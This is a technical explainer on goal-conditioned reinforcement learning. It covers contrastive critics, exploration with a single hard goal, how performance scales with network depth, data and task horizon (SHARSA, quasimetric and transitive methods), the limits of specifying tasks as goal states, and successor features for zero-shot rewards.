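Relabelled imitation learns from the 26 attempts that reached this goal, and the robot took the bad action in 18 of them. It doesn't count the 72 attempts where the bad action led elsewhere as failures, because it relabels them as successes for other goals. The resulting policy reaches the goal about 38% of the time, compared with 26% in the data and 80% if the robot always took the good action.

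The contrastive critic divides by how often each action occurs. Here p(g) is 0.26, so the bad action scores log(0.2/0.26) and the good action scores log(0.8/0.26), and the policy picks the good action. If the goal were rarer across the whole dataset, both scores would rise by the same amount, so the policy would still pick the good action.

Imitation goes wrong here because the outcome is partly luck and the robot took the bad action much more often than the good one, so the bad action can collect most of the successes. If the bad action never reached the goal and the good one always did, all the relabelled examples would show the good action, however rarely the robot had taken it. If the robot had taken each action 50 times, imitation would pick the good one 80% of the time.

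Hindsight replay falls in between. If the agent had been aiming for this goal in all 100 attempts, and stored each attempt once with that goal and once with the state it reached as the goal, the bad action would appear to succeed 36 times out of 108 and the good one 16 times out of 18. Both rates are too high, but the good action still ranks above the bad one. Without the original goals, every stored example involving this goal would be a success, and the two actions would look equally good. An unlabelled recording has no original goals, so a learner needs another source of failed examples. Contrastive learning uses the random states for comparison.

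Collecting new data can make the imitating agent less likely to pick the bad action, or more likely. If it makes another 100 attempts, picking the bad action 69% of the time, and learns only from those, the bad action's probability falls to 36%. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, however, the agent took random actions for the first 10,000 steps and after that always took its most probable action. In this example, it would take the bad action in all 100 new attempts, and training on both rounds together would raise the bad action's probability to 83%.

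Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, identify this as a general weakness of self-imitation, in which an agent's early habits become its training examples. Their agent uses each trajectory twice. It imitates the trajectory as a way of reaching the states in it, and if the trajectory ended far from the original goal, it also learns that the actions were a poor way of reaching that goal. A second network estimates this distance by learning which states occur close together in time, so nobody has to write a distance formula. They report that this matches or beats the leading methods based on relabelled imitation and hindsight replay. The method needs the original goals, which an agent has for its own attempts but not for unlabelled recordings from elsewhere.

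The contrastive critic is also limited, because it can identify the good action only if the recordings contain enough examples of it, and ten attempts are few. In the offline setting, Eysenbach and colleagues penalise departures from the recorded actions. This protects the policy from badly estimated scores but also pulls it back towards the actions the robot usually took in the recordings.

### One hard goal

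An agent without recordings has to make its own trajectories, and relabelling only helps with states like those it has already reached. If the arm never touches the cube, every relabelled goal has the cube in its starting position. The usual remedy is to have the agent practise on a range of goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues instead had their contrastive agent pursue the single hard goal in every attempt, while still using all the states it reached as goals for training.

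The researchers had expected this to fail, because the critic's scores for a goal are close to meaningless until the agent has reached it, and nothing in the algorithm explicitly rewards exploring. On each of the three robot-arm tasks, a random policy took 75 million steps without succeeding once. The table gives the details for these tasks and the maze mentioned earlier.

| Task | Random attempts without a success | Average attempts before the agent's first success |
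|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Block between bins | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The arm learned simpler skills first. It learned to move its hand around, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up, all before it first completed the task. Agents trained from different random starting points found different solutions. In the block task, one pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it over, while another picked it up gently and dropped it in.

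This single-goal agent reached higher success rates than one that practised on a random mix of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. It also did much better than a standard algorithm with dense rewards, and the same algorithm with hindsight replay rarely reached the goal. But Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that, with hindsight replay, practising on many goals sped up learning even when only one mattered. Whether it is better to practise on a single goal therefore seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

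Single-goal exploration also became much less effective when Liu and colleagues replaced the critic's two separate networks with one network that took the state, action and goal together. Training the policy only on the hard goal, instead of on all the goals in the buffer, made it worse too. They admit that they have no clear theory of why the method works. Their tests count an attempt as a success if the agent gets close to the goal even once, so the results do not show that it can stay there.

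#### A partial explanation

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation based on the critic's lists of numbers. They assume that training makes u(s, a) equal to the average v of the states that follow. An agent that maximises u(s, a) · v(g) then behaves as if it received a reward of

v(s) · v(g)

in every state s it visits. This reward is high wherever the critic represents a state as similar to the goal, whether or not the state is really near it.

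At first, the critic represents all states almost identically, so they all look similar to the goal. As the agent explores, training separates the states it has visited, because features they all share do not help tell them apart. Visited states then look less similar to the goal, while unvisited states still look similar to it, so the agent moves on to those. Once the agent reaches the goal, the critic represents states along the successful route as more similar to the goal, and the agent follows that route again.

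Bastankhah and colleagues tested this account by altering the representations directly. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent made detours into the patch, even on attempts when it later reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found another way round. A simple version without neural networks, which kept a short list of numbers for each state, also explored well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Storing a separate similarity score for every pair of states, instead of these lists, required about 100 times as much experience.

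These interventions are good evidence that similarity to the goal drives the agent's behaviour. The mathematical account is less complete. It keeps the goal's representation fixed while the agent explores, and it requires all the lists to have the same length when treated as vectors, a restriction the original agent did not have. It also gives no limit on how many attempts the agent needs, and in the worst case it might have to visit every state.

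Giving an agent a goal it cannot reach is not yet a dependable way to make it explore everything. In the simplified maze, an agent with an imaginary goal kept moving to rooms it had not visited. But when Liu and colleagues gave their original agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head for the goal, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored.

#### Teams with a shared goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to teams. Each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its own actions, but all share one policy network and one goal. The critic learns which team outcomes followed an individual agent's actions and uses the negative distance as its score.

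They tested it on battles from the video game StarCraft II, where the goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. In the simplest of five battles, the contrastive team won about three times as often as the best standard method. In the other four, it was the only method that won. In one of these four, the team had not yet won after two million training steps, but it had tried several strategies. At first its units fled to the edge of the map, and later they stood still and shot at approaching enemies. By four million steps, they were concentrating their fire and retreating between shots.

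The rival methods received a reward only for winning, although some were designed for richer rewards. The contrastive team received no reward for partial progress either, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But its goal was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero, so relabelling could also use every higher total as a practice goal. A lost battle still contained examples of how to reduce the enemies' health from 100 to 60, whereas a win-or-lose reward gives no information about such intermediate steps. Nimonkar and colleagues report that the method also works with less carefully chosen goals, but that expressing the same task differently can affect learning.

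They also split single simulated robots into teams of agents, with one agent for each limb. On two tasks that involved moving the robot to a goal, the teams learned faster than one agent controlling the whole body. They suggest this is because each agent controls fewer joints and so has fewer possible policies to search.

### Goals that agents set themselves

Single-goal exploration requires someone to know the goal before training, so an agent preparing for unknown tasks has to find its own goals to practise. Several methods try to choose goals of intermediate difficulty, much as AlphaNIST chose its starting states. GoalGAN trains a network to generate such goals. In asymmetric self-play, one policy, "Alice", changes the environment, and another, "Bob", has to repeat or undo the change. Alice's actions show that Bob's goal is achievable, at least when Bob has to repeat the change.

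Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, argues that these methods measure difficulty too early. A goal that the agent misses on its first attempt may be easy after some practice. In his method, ULEE, the agent gets several attempts at a goal and can use its memory of earlier ones. The difficulty is

d = 1 − (success rate over the last K attempts).

If the agent fails its first six attempts and succeeds in three of the next four, its overall success rate is 30%, which suggests a hard goal. With K = 4, the difficulty is only 0.25.

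Measuring the difficulty of every possible goal this way would take too many attempts, so ULEE trains a network to predict it from recent results. A separate goal-search policy explores each environment and earns more reward for reaching states with higher predicted difficulty. ULEE then picks a practice goal at random from the states this policy found, using only those with predicted difficulty between a lower and an upper limit.

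The trained agent has to discover its task by trying actions and observing when it gets a reward, whereas the other agents in this section receive the goal as an input. This is useful if the task is hard to express as a state, but someone must still provide a reward when the agent is deployed.

Pappalardo tested ULEE in small grid worlds with objects, rooms and hidden rules about how the objects interact. ULEE's agents explored and adapted better than agents trained from scratch, agents pre-trained to produce distinguishable behaviours, and agents that chose their practice goals in other ways. The advantage also held for new goals, rules and room layouts.

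A person still decides what can count as a goal. In most experiments, a goal was a count of each type of object in the grid, so the agent practised making objects appear and disappear but not arranging them in particular places. In an alternative version, a goal was an exact arrangement of the grid and the agent's position. The goal-selection system also had access to the complete state of the world during training, although the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area. A robot in a real kitchen would have to choose its practice goals from what its own sensors can detect.

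## Whether goal-reaching improves with network size, data and task length

Language models have improved as developers gave them more parameters and more text. Goal-reaching is a promising counterpart to next-token prediction only if it improves in a similar way. Researchers use the word "scaling" for three kinds of improvement, which need separate tests:

- *Larger networks*: does the agent do better with more layers, or with more units in each layer?
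- *More data*: does it do better with more recorded steps?
- *Harder tasks*: does it still succeed when the goal is thousands of steps away?

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a post by one of the researchers who ran the largest test on stored data, also distinguishes solving more tasks from solving harder ones. A network that has learned a thousand short tasks may still fail to finish a long one.

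### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones with the contrastive method, in which the critic learns to tell real futures from random ones. Their agents learned online, without rewards or demonstrations, on ten simulated tasks. A robot arm moved objects, a four-legged ant ran through mazes, and a humanoid ran to targets in the open or mazes. The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

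Very deep networks are hard to train, because each added layer can distort what the earlier layers computed. Wang and colleagues used *residual connections*, which add the output of a block of layers to its input:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers that enters block i, and Fᵢ is the function its four layers compute. If these layers have nothing useful to add, they can output zeros, and the block then passes its input on unchanged. Two other standard components were necessary: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in each layer at a similar size, and a smooth activation function called Swish.

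| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Arm, hard pushing | 171 | 410 | 2.4 |
| Arm, moving objects between bins | 38 | 219 | 5.7 |
| Ant, "hardest" maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
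| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 |

Wang and colleagues summarise these gains as 2- to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks on which the small network scored almost nothing. In the big humanoid maze, for example, the 64-layer agent still spent only 6% of the attempt near its goal. The humanoid's gain on open ground is more impressive, because it went from almost never being at its goal to spending most of the attempt there.

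The deep contrastive agents beat every other method on eight of the ten tasks, all but the two humanoid mazes, where SAC, a standard algorithm based on temporal-difference learning, learned faster early on. The other methods used networks of ordinary size, but this doesn't explain their lower scores, because performance stayed the same or fell when Wang and colleagues gave more than four layers to SAC and to two temporal-difference methods with hindsight relabelling.

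Adding depth also helped more than adding width. On all three tasks in this comparison, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 2,048 units, although the wider network had many more weights.

Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers in the big ant maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. The humanoid's behaviour also changed, from falling or throwing itself at the goal with 4 layers to walking there upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, it struggled and fell with 64 layers but learned to vault the wall with 256. But depth does not guarantee a careful approach. The 32-layer survival agent described earlier still lunged at its target because its objective depended only on how soon it arrived.

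Performance in the U-shaped maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though only the critic's two networks were that deep. The policy had 512 layers because its training became unstable at 1,024. Training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

### Why depth helped

A better network could learn more from the same experience, or it could lead the agent to places where there is more to learn. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training three networks at once. A collector network acted in the environment and stored its experience. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that stored experience.

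When a deep network collected the data, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one on all three tasks tested. Both learners had the same data, so the deep one must have learned more from it. When a 4-layer network collected the data, both learners did about equally badly because the shallow collector had explored too little. Depth therefore improved both exploration and learning, but the deep learner's extra capacity was of little use without good data.

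In one ant maze, the ant has to start by moving away from the goal to get around a wall. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with the wall in between. A shaping bonus based on straight-line distance makes the same mistake, but here the mistake came from training rather than from a hand-written reward. The 64-layer critic learned to give high values along the route that the ant could actually take.

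### A billion recorded steps

An offline agent cannot use a better network to collect better data. To test how more data affects such agents, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) generated reward-free datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions (recorded steps) for *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. Typical datasets in this field have about a million.

The tasks came from OGBench, which has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets, and includes tasks more than five times as long as those in earlier benchmarks. The horizon study used its hardest ones and added a harder one:

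- a robot arm arranges eight cubes
- the arm solves "Lights Out", a puzzle in which pressing a button also changes its neighbours, with 20 or 24 buttons
- a humanoid walks through a giant maze.

The scripts that generated the recordings had no access to the test goals. They moved random cubes, pressed random buttons and walked to random points.

Park and colleagues removed most of the usual reasons for failure. The agent received exact positions instead of camera images, and its goals contained only the relevant information, such as where the cubes should be. They left out some test goals that might have required generalising far beyond the data. They also checked that the same methods could solve easier versions of the tasks, with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts.

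The table shows success rates in per cent with a billion transitions of training data. Flow behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, while IQL and SAC+BC learn by temporal differences. SAC+BC is a version of SAC that also keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. The maze figures are from an earlier point in training than the others.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant maze |
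|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow behaviour cloning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQL | 0 | 19 | 12 | 3 |
| Contrastive | 0 | 19 | 12 | 62 |
| SAC+BC | 0 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

None of the four methods solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with eight cubes. The puzzle scores make the methods look more capable than they are. Each task has five test goals, and on the 20-button puzzle the contrastive agent reached one of them 96% of the time and never reached the other four. Its 62% score in the maze averages four training runs with very different results.

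More data helped some methods up to a point. On the 20-button puzzle, the contrastive method rose from 0% with 10 million transitions to 15% with 100 million and 19% with a billion. SAC+BC did not improve, scoring 17% with a million transitions and 16% with a billion.

A larger network did not fix SAC+BC either. Park and colleagues trained versions with up to 591 million parameters, about 35 times as many as the original. The largest took eight days to train. The added size helped somewhat on some tasks, but the eight-cube score stayed at zero. They also tried Transformers (the type of network behind language models), larger batches, five times as much training and several other changes. Some of these helped in the maze, but none fixed the problem on all four tasks. A still larger model might have done better, but they consider a method unscalable if it needs an impractical amount of computing.

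### How errors build up

Park and colleagues blame task length. With temporal-difference learning, an error in the critic's estimate for one state spreads to its estimates for earlier states, and in a longer task these errors can build up over more steps. Next-token prediction avoids this problem because its target is a real token from the text.

They tested the explanation on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states, each with a correct action that moves the agent forward and a wrong one that sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps remaining.

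One algorithm used one-step updates and the other used 64-step updates, which add up the costs of 64 recorded steps before using the critic's estimate. Each algorithm received a type of dataset suited to it, and the datasets covered all states evenly, so missing data could not explain a failure.

As the lock grew from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step algorithm's success rate fell faster than the other algorithm's. Both algorithms matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step algorithm's value estimates were much further from the true values. Its errors also grew with distance from the end of the lock, as expected if errors carry over from each step to the one before it. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

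A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the agent is 1,024 steps from the end and every backup, meaning every update that passes a value back, adds an error of 0.01:

- one-step updates: 1,024 backups × 0.01 = 10.24
- 64-step updates: 16 backups × 0.01 = 0.16.

These are upper-end figures because they assume that all the errors have the same sign and that there is no discounting. If the errors were independent and random in sign, their totals would typically be about 0.32 and 0.04.

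An error of ten steps out of a thousand can make the agent choose the wrong action. The largest errors occur where the two actions differ least, at the first state of the lock. A wrong action there wastes just one step, because the agent is already at the start. An error of 10.24 steps that affected only one of the actions could easily reverse the choice, while an error of 0.16 could not.

Accumulated error cannot explain every failure in the table. Behaviour cloning has no critic, and the contrastive critic learns from states that actually followed, so neither method passes errors back in this way, yet both failed with eight cubes. Park and colleagues suggest a second problem: a policy has to turn a distant goal into an immediate action. The right movement for the next twentieth of a second depends on the whole plan, and that relationship may be too complicated for one network to learn directly.

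### Joining recordings

The cube task is also hard because there is a negligible chance that any one recording shows the arm moving all eight cubes to the right places. Each recording contains about ten separate actions, such as moving a random cube to a random place. The agent therefore has to join parts of different recordings, which researchers call *stitching*.

Stitching can correct poor behaviour by combining the good parts of two clumsy attempts. Park and colleagues distinguish this from *goal stitching*, which is useful even when every recording is perfect. If one recording shows a red cube being moved and another shows a blue cube being moved, joining them produces a policy that moves both.

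Temporal-difference learning is the only one of the two ways of training a critic that stitches recordings together by itself. Suppose one recording goes from A to B in 3 steps, another goes from B to C in 4, and none goes from A to C. If a goal's value is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach it, and γ = 0.9, the value of C from A should be 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A Monte Carlo method has no recording from which to learn this value.

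Neural networks can sometimes fill such gaps by generalising. Wang and colleagues trained simulated ants in a U-shaped maze on goals at most 3 units from the start and tested them on goals up to about 6 units away. The 4-layer agent reached only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, while the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the hardest, even though its contrastive objective does not explicitly join trajectories.

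In offline learning, one-step temporal differences stitch but accumulate errors over long tasks. Monte Carlo estimates avoid those errors but do not stitch by themselves, so most proposed remedies try to combine the strengths of both.

### Longer updates and intermediate goals

The simplest remedy is the one from the combination lock. An *n-step return* uses n recorded rewards before it turns to the critic:

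rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₜ₊ₙ, a′, g).

With n = 50, a task of 1,000 steps needs 20 backups instead of 1,000. But the critic is then trained as if the robot would behave as it did in those 50 recorded steps. If the robot wandered in a circle during them, the detour lowers the estimated value of the action that came before it. A longer return also includes more of the randomness in a particular recording.

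Another remedy is a *hierarchy*, in which one policy chooses a nearby subgoal and another chooses actions to reach it. Each then has an easier job than a single policy that must turn a distant goal into a movement. Park and colleagues combined this with n-step returns in a method called SHARSA:

1. A high-level policy, trained by copying the recordings, proposes 32 states that the agent might reach in the next 25 or 50 steps on its way to the goal.
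2. A critic trained with n-step returns scores the proposals, and the agent picks the best one as its subgoal.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by copying, chooses an action that leads towards the subgoal.

Double SHARSA adds a similar selection to the third step, so the agent also compares 32 possible actions there. The table shows success rates in per cent with a billion transitions. The maze figures are again from earlier in training.

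| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC, one-step | 0 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| SAC+BC, n-step | 0 | 71 | 36 | 82 |
| Two-level behaviour cloning | 27 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 48 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 59 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that accumulated error matters, because the two versions of SAC+BC have the same networks and differ mainly in the length of the update. But longer updates made no difference with eight cubes. Splitting the policy in two raised behaviour cloning from 0% to 27% on that task, without any critic. Task length therefore seems to cause two separate problems, and which one matters more depends on the task.

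Longer updates need a lot of data. On the 20-button puzzle with only a million transitions, n-step SAC+BC scored 0%, while the one-step version scored 17%. Both versions of SHARSA also scored close to zero on the puzzles with this little data. A researcher using a dataset of ordinary size could therefore have dismissed the methods that later did best.

SHARSA and double SHARSA were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but they did not master them. With a billion transitions, SHARSA reached one of the five cube arrangements 99% of the time and none of the others more than 6% of the time. Ten times as much data had made it worse, since its average on this task was 36% with 100 million transitions. Park and colleagues point out that n-step returns and two-level hierarchies shorten the horizon only by a fixed factor, so if a task becomes a hundred times longer, the chain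 of backups does too. Increasing n shortens the chain, but the recorded behaviour then has to be good over longer stretches.

### Distances that must add up

Reaching a goal has a structure that rewards in general lack. Let d(s, g) be the smallest number of steps from s to g. If actions have predictable results, then for any intermediate state w,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

This is the *triangle inequality*. Going through w is one way to get to g, so the shortest route cannot be longer. Unlike ordinary distance, d can depend on direction. For example, putting a cube back on a table takes much longer than knocking it off. A distance that obeys the triangle inequality but need not be the same in both directions is called a *quasimetric*.

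Researchers can build a network whose outputs always obey the triangle inequality. If such a network has learned that B is 3 steps from A and C is 4 steps from B, it cannot estimate that C is more than 7 steps from A. The network therefore does some stitching automatically, without a long series of one-step updates.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances*, combined such a network with multistep returns. An earlier account of the method, *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), connects distance to value with the formula

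V(s, g) = V(g, g) × e^(−d(s, g)),

where d now measures distance in units that depend on the discount factor. The value of a state falls exponentially as the goal gets further away. To update a distance, the method takes a random number K of recorded steps and adds their cost to the estimated distance from the state they led to. In units of steps, if K is 30 and the critic puts the goal 50 steps beyond that point, the target is 80. The recorded steps may include a detour, which would make 80 too high, but the triangle inequality can lower the estimate if the critic knows a shorter route.

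Zheng and colleagues report that the method beats earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps, even when the agent sees only images. It also worked on a real robot arm, which combined several behaviours learned from unlabelled camera recordings. They describe it as the first method of its kind to do this without a separate planner or other hand-assembled stages. This test is especially relevant because the horizon study deliberately removed the difficulty of learning from images.

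*Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that the multistep quasimetric method relies on stronger assumptions about values than methods that update one step at a time, and that its performance can suffer when those assumptions do not fit the task.

### Divide and conquer

The triangle inequality can also serve as an update rule. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive RL*, start from the fact that the best possible value is γ raised to the shortest distance. Adding two distances then corresponds to multiplying two values, which gives the update

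V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) × V(w, g).

In the earlier example, the value of B from A is 0.9³ and the value of C from B is 0.9⁴, so their product is 0.9⁷, the correct value of C from A. Once the critic has learned the values for single steps, it can combine them into values for 2 steps, then 4, then 8. Ideally, it reaches 1,024 steps in ten rounds, compared with 1,024 one-step backups.

Fewer rounds do not guarantee a smaller error, because each long estimate inherits the errors of two shorter ones. If every combination added 0.01 steps to the distance, always in the same direction, the total error over 1,024 steps would be 10.23 steps, almost the same as with one-step updates. If every round overestimated distances by 1%, the total error after ten rounds would be only about 10%, while one-step updates would compound the 1% more than a thousand times. The benefit depends on the kind of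 errors a network makes, so it has to be tested in experiments.

The idea goes back to Kaelbling's 1993 work on goals, but versions without a separate planner had worked only in simple two-dimensional worlds. With thousands of possible intermediate states, the critic will usually overestimate at least one, and taking the maximum selects that one. To address this, Park and colleagues consider only intermediate states that lie between the start and the goal in the same recording. They also replace the strict maximum with a softer rule that gives more weight to targets above the current estimate than to those below it. Finally, they give more weight to short segments, since the long estimates depend on them.

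The comparison of update rules kept most other parts of the algorithm the same and used the billion-transition datasets from the horizon study for training. Success rates are in per cent.

| Update rule | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step temporal difference | 19 | 13 | 3 |
| Monte Carlo | 47 | 37 | 79 |
| Transitive RL | 97 | 51 | 79 |

Transitive RL did about as well as n-step updates with the best n for each task, without the need to choose n. An earlier quasimetric method, QRL, scored 3% in the maze and 0% on both puzzles, so the triangle inequality alone is not enough. On ten standard OGBench environments, most with shorter tasks, Transitive RL averaged 55% and IQL 54%, so its advantage seems to be specific to long tasks.

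The comparison leaves out the eight-cube task because no method without a hierarchy had made progress on it. On the other tasks, Transitive RL is not clearly better than double SHARSA, which scored 96%, 59% and 59% after a million training steps. The two approaches address different problems, so it would make sense to combine them.

Restricting the intermediate states has the drawback that, in training, each start and its goal come from the same recording. The algorithm is never trained directly to reach a goal in one recording from a state in another, so it depends on the network to generalise across recordings.

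Transitive RL also assumes that actions have predictable results. In the earlier example of 100 one-action attempts, one action reached the goal 20% of the time and the other 80%. Transitive RL would value them equally, because each takes one step when it works. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method's values are biased when outcomes involve chance. *GTRL* (2026) tries to correct this by adding a one-step temporal-difference update, which accounts for the different states an action can lead to. Another follow-up, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), keeps the assumption of predictable actions.

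### Why the two main findings differ

One study found that much larger networks greatly improved goal-reaching agents, while the other found that neither larger networks nor a thousand times more data was enough. Their experiments differed in almost every way.

| | Wang and colleagues | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent's own, gathered during training | Fixed recordings made by scripts |
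| What they increased | Layers, from 4 to 1,024 | Transitions, from 1 million to 1 billion; parameters, to 591 million |
| Method in the larger networks | Contrastive | Temporal-difference (SAC+BC) |
| Tasks | Running through mazes, moving objects | Arranging eight cubes, solving button puzzles, crossing a giant maze |
| Score | Time near the goal | Share of attempts that reach the goal |
| What they made easier | Exact states, plentiful simulated practice | Exact states, broad data, no need to explore |

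The choice of algorithm explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues found that temporal-difference methods gained nothing from extra layers, so their results give little reason to expect much from a 591-million-parameter SAC+BC. Task length matters too. Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives almost no weight to a goal 1,000 steps away, while the hardest tasks in the horizon study used 0.999 and could take thousands of steps.

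The source of the data may matter most, because the two studies largely agree on stored data. Wang and colleagues also tried their deep contrastive networks on stored OGBench data and found little sign that depth helped. When they went from 4 layers to 64, performance fell sharply in two of three environments and rose slightly in the third.

This result is puzzling because, in the collector experiment, a deep network did benefit from data it had not gathered. One possible reason for the difference is that the collector kept improving and supplying new experience, whereas a fixed dataset never changes. Another is that OGBench's standard datasets are small enough for a deep network to memorise. Training a 64-layer contrastive network on the billion-transition recordings would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study did this.

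## What a goal state leaves unsaid

Larger networks and longer updates can help an agent reach the goals it is given, but they can't correct a goal that describes the task badly. A goal state describes how things should be at the end, while many ordinary instructions also specify how fast to get there, what to avoid on the way or how long the result should last. Only some of these requirements can be expressed in a goal state, with a little work.

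### Four awkward instructions

| Instruction | Obvious goal state | What goes wrong | What would express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run as fast as possible | Moving at 5 metres per second | Nobody knows the top speed in advance | No goal state, except in a race to a finish line |
| Carry the soup without spilling | Bowl on the table | An empty bowl also counts | A richer state that includes the amount of soup |
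| Keep the room tidy | A photo of the tidy room | A book on a different shelf counts as a failure | A richer state with a test for tidiness; no goal state for "as tidy as possible" |
| Fetch the cup but break nothing | Cup in the robot's hand | Breakages don't count | A richer state with a record of breakages; sometimes a sequence of goals |

Running as fast as possible is hard to specify as a goal state, because a goal state is a target to hit rather than a quantity to maximise. Suppose a robot can run at up to 6 metres per second and its goal speed allows an error of 0.1. If the goal is 5, the robot has no reason to go faster than 5.1. If the goal is 8, it never succeeds, so running at 6 scores the same as standing still. A finish line solves this, because the speed criterion gives a higher score for arriving sooner. But the robot may then dive across the line and fall over, as the humanoid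 with the survival objective did at its target.

Spilling soup changes the final state, so the goal test can detect spills if the state includes the amount of soup in the bowl. The test's tolerance must then be chosen carefully. If the test combines metres and litres into one distance and allows an error of 0.05, a robot that puts the bowl in exactly the right place can still spill 50 millilitres. With a tolerance of 0.5, the robot can pass even if the bowl is empty.

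A goal state also treats all failures alike. Spilling the soup scores 0, the same as leaving it on the stove, even if it lands on a child. Suppose a fast walk delivers the soup at step 10 but spills it one time in ten, while a slow walk delivers it at step 30 and never spills. With γ = 0.99, the fast walk has a speed score of 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81, and the slow walk has 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, so the robot walks fast.

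The occupancy criterion suits a task like keeping a room tidy because it gives credit for every step the room stays tidy. A room can be tidy in many ways, so the goal has to be a test that accepts many arrangements. Even then, one toy on the floor scores the same as fifty. In a house with small children, the room might never pass the test, and the robot would get no credit for picking anything up. Subtracting a point for each misplaced object would fix this, but it would mean specifying the task with a reward function instead of a goal.

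In the cup example, a goal of "cup in hand and vase on its shelf" protects the vase but not the lamp. A goal that specifies the complete state of the house would protect everything, but it would also require the cat to be back on its chair. A better solution is to add a flag to the state that switches on when the robot breaks something, and require it to be off at the end. A flag can record any yes-or-no fact about the past, although someone has to build a detector for each one. A sequence of goals can steer the robot around a vase, but only if the person setting the goals knows where the vase is. Sequences are more useful when the order matters, as in washing vegetables before cooking them.

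### Stating a reward after training

The main technical response to these difficulties is to let people specify a reward, but only after training. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first trains on recordings without rewards. It is then given a reward function and has to act well on it without further training. Researchers often call the trained agents *behavioural foundation models*. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) treats goal-reaching as a practical case of zero-shot reinforcement learning, limited to rewards that single out the goal.

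Normally, a new reward means learning new Q values. *Successor features* avoid this by separating what will happen from how good it is. The method describes each state by a list of numbers φ(s), its *features*. The agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect after an action:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ],

where s₁ is the state right after the action. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w · φ(s). The value of the action is then the same weighted sum of the totals:

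Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a).

The agent can learn ψ without any reward, and a person supplies the weights w later.

For example, a household robot has two features. The first is 1 when the robot is in the kitchen, and the second is 1 when it is on a wet floor. The robot can cut across a puddle just inside the kitchen door or go round by another door.

| Action | Expected time in kitchen | Expected time on wet floor | Value with weights (1, 0) | Value with weights (1, −2) |
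|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut across | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Go round | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The robot cuts across the wet floor with weights (1, 0) and goes round it with weights (1, −2). It switches routes, without any further learning, when the penalty for a step on the wet floor exceeds the reward for a step in the kitchen.

A person who doesn't want to pick weights can score a few states instead. Suppose they give 1 to a dry spot in the kitchen, −1 to a wet spot in the kitchen and −2 to a wet spot in the hallway. Linear regression finds the weights that make

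Σ (w · φ(s) − score)²

as small as possible. Here, the weights (1, −2) match all three scores exactly. A few scores are enough because there are only two features. With 512 features, regression needs at least 512 scored states to settle every weight, unless it makes further assumptions. In benchmarks, a program usually does the scoring, so they don't show how well this works when a person has to do it.

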